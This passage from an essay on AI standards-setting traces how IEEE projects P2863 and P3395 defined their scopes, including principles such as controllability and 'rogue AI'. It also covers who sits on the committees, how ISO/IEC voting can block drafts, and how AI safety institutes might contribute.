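The Standards Board authorised project P2863 on 13 February 2020. In October 2025, the committee that handles new projects recommended an extension to 31 December 2026, according to IEEE SA. The project's original four-year term had ended in 2024, so the group had probably received an earlier extension. Draft D2 followed in March 2026, and the board approved the standard on 4 June.

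Under the rules, March was probably already late to raise a new subject. A group normally submits its papers at least 40 days before the board meets, in this case by 25 April. If the 60-day public review had finished by then, the first ballot must have opened by 24 February. Draft D2 was therefore probably a revised text for a later round, when the group may have been able to refuse comments on unchanged passages.

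The subjects changed a lot between 2020 and 2026. The 2020 scope, as reproduced by AI Standards Hub, listed five governance criteria and a few process steps. The 2026 column comes from the keywords.

| Type | In the 2020 scope | In the 2026 keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Safety, transparency, accountability | The same three |
| Principle | Minimising bias | Non-discrimination |
| Principle | Responsibility | No keyword of its own |
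| Principle | Not listed | Privacy, security, human oversight, controllability, explainability, trustworthiness, competency, effectiveness, well-being, social balance, "stewardship and environmental sustainability" |
| Process | Performance auditing | Auditing |
| Process | Training and compliance | No keyword of their own |
| Process | Not listed | Red teaming, incident response, life cycle oversight, ethics oversight, value chain management, stakeholder engagement, intellectual property assessment |

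The keywords combine stewardship and environmental sustainability into one principle, so eleven of the fifteen principles have no direct counterpart in the 2020 list. The original scope introduced its criteria with "such as", so the group could add to them without exceeding its authorisation. This is good evidence that a working group can greatly expand the subjects in its original scope. The additions include controllability and the environmental principle, two of the principles most relevant to extreme or non-human harm.

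The comparison doesn't show who proposed the new principles, which could have come from the drafters or from comments in the ballot. Some may also reflect changes in the field, since red teaming of language models was much less common in 2020. The founders may have intended others from the start, because a one-sentence scope mentions fewer subjects than a list of 27 keywords.

IEEE SA's public record of the standard names Marchant as chair but doesn't list the other participants. Because IEEE has approved 2863, anyone can ask the parent committee's chair for a list of the balloting group's members, with their affiliations and interest categories. The minutes of working group meetings also record who attended and whom they worked for. A claim that a particular company or institute shaped the text would need evidence of this kind.

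### The P3395 group and "rogue AI"

A group can also narrow its subject. For example, IEEE project P3395, which the Standards Board authorised in September 2023, deals with safeguards for AI models. Its official scope, given in IEEE SA's *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, includes "malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AI's". The public description of 2863 contains nothing as direct about AI that escapes human control.

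A year later, ten members of the group, including its chair, Marina Cortês, published a white paper that took a different view. *AI Horizon Scanning* (Cortês, Liddle et al., 2024) says that artificial general intelligence (AGI) poses no threat to human existence, and that the group's work will therefore not cover risks from AGI in any form. The paper represents only its authors' views, not IEEE's, but the chair's opinion is likely to carry weight in the group.

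They worry that attention to an AGI apocalypse distracts people from the dangers of narrower systems, and that repeated predictions of doom make people feel helpless. They compare these predictions to some commentators' early fears that radio would end democracy. The comparison is a useful warning against exaggeration, but the fact that people overestimated one technology is little evidence about the next.

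Cortês and colleagues also mention a claim by the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning-puzzle competition, that progress towards AGI had stalled. That claim is out of date, because the organisers have since verified scores above 97 per cent on the first version of the test. A high score doesn't prove that a system is AGI or dangerous, however.

The group is instead concerned about cascade failures, in which one fault spreads through connected systems. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled about 8.5 million machines, which people had to restart individually. AI did not cause this, but Cortês and colleagues fear that heavy dependence on AI could make such failures more common. They recommend testing updates before release and forbidding single points of failure in critical infrastructure.

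These measures could prevent many deaths without anyone having to agree about AGI. They would help in the earlier example, where power companies, a water utility and an ambulance service all rent the same model, but would do much less about a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

The white paper does contain an idea that would help with pathogens. OpenAI reported in January 2024 that its models were at most mildly useful for creating biological threats. Cortês and colleagues reply that the study's sample was too small to rule out an effect, and that companies afraid of a bad result may be tempted to run tests that can't detect one. A standard could require a developer to show that its test was large enough to find a serious danger.

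Someone who wants P3395 to address loss of control can point to its official scope, which mentions "rogue AI's". If the draft contains nothing about them, the group would struggle to dismiss a proposed clause as out of scope, though it could still disagree with it. The project's four-year limit falls in 2027, so the group will have to finish by around then or ask for more time.

### Who sits on the committees

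An undated membership list from the IEEE Computer Society gives some idea of who serves on the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee, which oversees both projects. These are the affiliations of 21 people who appear consecutively in its alphabetical list:

| Affiliation | Number |
|---|---|
| Companies, including Lenovo and Lockheed Martin | 6 |
| Universities | 5 |
| "Self" | 4 |
| City governments | 2 |
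| Research institutes | 2 |
| None given | 2 |

None of the 21 people lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta as an affiliation, which fits Cihon's older finding that leading AI laboratories were mostly absent from standards work. But one comes from the Shanghai AI Lab, and the sample is too small to show that the American laboratories are missing from the whole committee. It also doesn't show who belongs to the 2863 working group. Marchant and his colleague Gutierrez are both among the 21.

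*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that IEEE is not truly international because its participants are disproportionately based in the United States. The sample of 21 people is more mixed, with eight affiliated outside the United States, seven affiliated inside it, and six whose location is unclear.

IEEE's formal safeguards against capture are the ballot limits, open meetings, disclosure of affiliations and the duty to report dominance. They do little to reduce the time and money needed to take part. A company can pay an employee to attend meetings for six years, while an independent researcher may have to attend in their spare time. Cortês and colleagues report that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, thinks the volunteer groups that review AI safety in critical systems are severely underfunded.

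### The ISO/IEC route

ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, where countries, not individuals, vote. Each country has one representative in ISO, usually its national standards body, and all votes count equally. The hospital engineer would have to take the sentence to their national body, which could submit it as a national comment or nominate the engineer to the international working group. National bodies set their own terms for joining, so the cost depends on the country.

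ISO and IEC act on proposals from their members rather than setting their own agenda. They typically revise standards every five years, which for ISO/IEC 42001 would mean around December 2028, although the committee can start earlier. A proposal is most likely to be accepted at the start of a revision, for the same reason as at IEEE.

Working group discussions are supposed to be technical and set aside national interests. The engineer would therefore do better to show how existing management systems fail to stop unsafe releases than to argue that the sentence supports a national AI policy. The sentence would also need the word "shall", which marks it as a requirement, because certification auditors check requirements.

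An ISO draft usually fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are negative, though this is worth checking against the current ISO/IEC Directives. If 30 national bodies vote, it takes eight to stop a draft that the other 22 support.

The number of votes needed to block a draft rises as the committee grows. The committee had 39 participating members in 2024, so ten could have blocked a draft if all of them had voted. With the more recent figure of 48, it would take 13. A group of countries that wanted stronger rules on catastrophic risk could block a weak text this way, but they would still need broad support to pass a stronger one.

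### What AI safety institutes could do

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. They could give national standards bodies technical knowledge that those bodies often lack. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* warns that national bodies rely on outside experts, which could let industry dominate their positions. An institute could offer advice without a commercial interest in AI, and one of its staff could represent the country in a working group.

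An institute could help with the engineer's sentence by explaining which tests detect dangerous capabilities reliably enough for a board to base a decision on them, and by telling the committee when a test has become obsolete. Its staff could do similar work at IEEE by joining a working group or a balloting group.

The paper compares three ways for institutes to cooperate on standards:

| Countries involved | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
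|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, including the US, the UK and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for the most capable models |
| The US and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The full ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

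The signatories could agree on a safety threshold among themselves and submit it to the ISO/IEC committee later. This would get a rule into use sooner and let the institutes test it first. But countries that had no part in writing the threshold might resent being asked to approve it, and 13 negative votes out of 48 would block it.

The paper also says that most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to do this work. At the time, the US institute already had an official role in standards, but the UK's, which the paper calls a leader in AI safety, did not. Governments have changed some of these bodies since 2024, and the UK's is now called the AI Security Institute. An engineer looking for an ally should first check whether the local institute works on standards.
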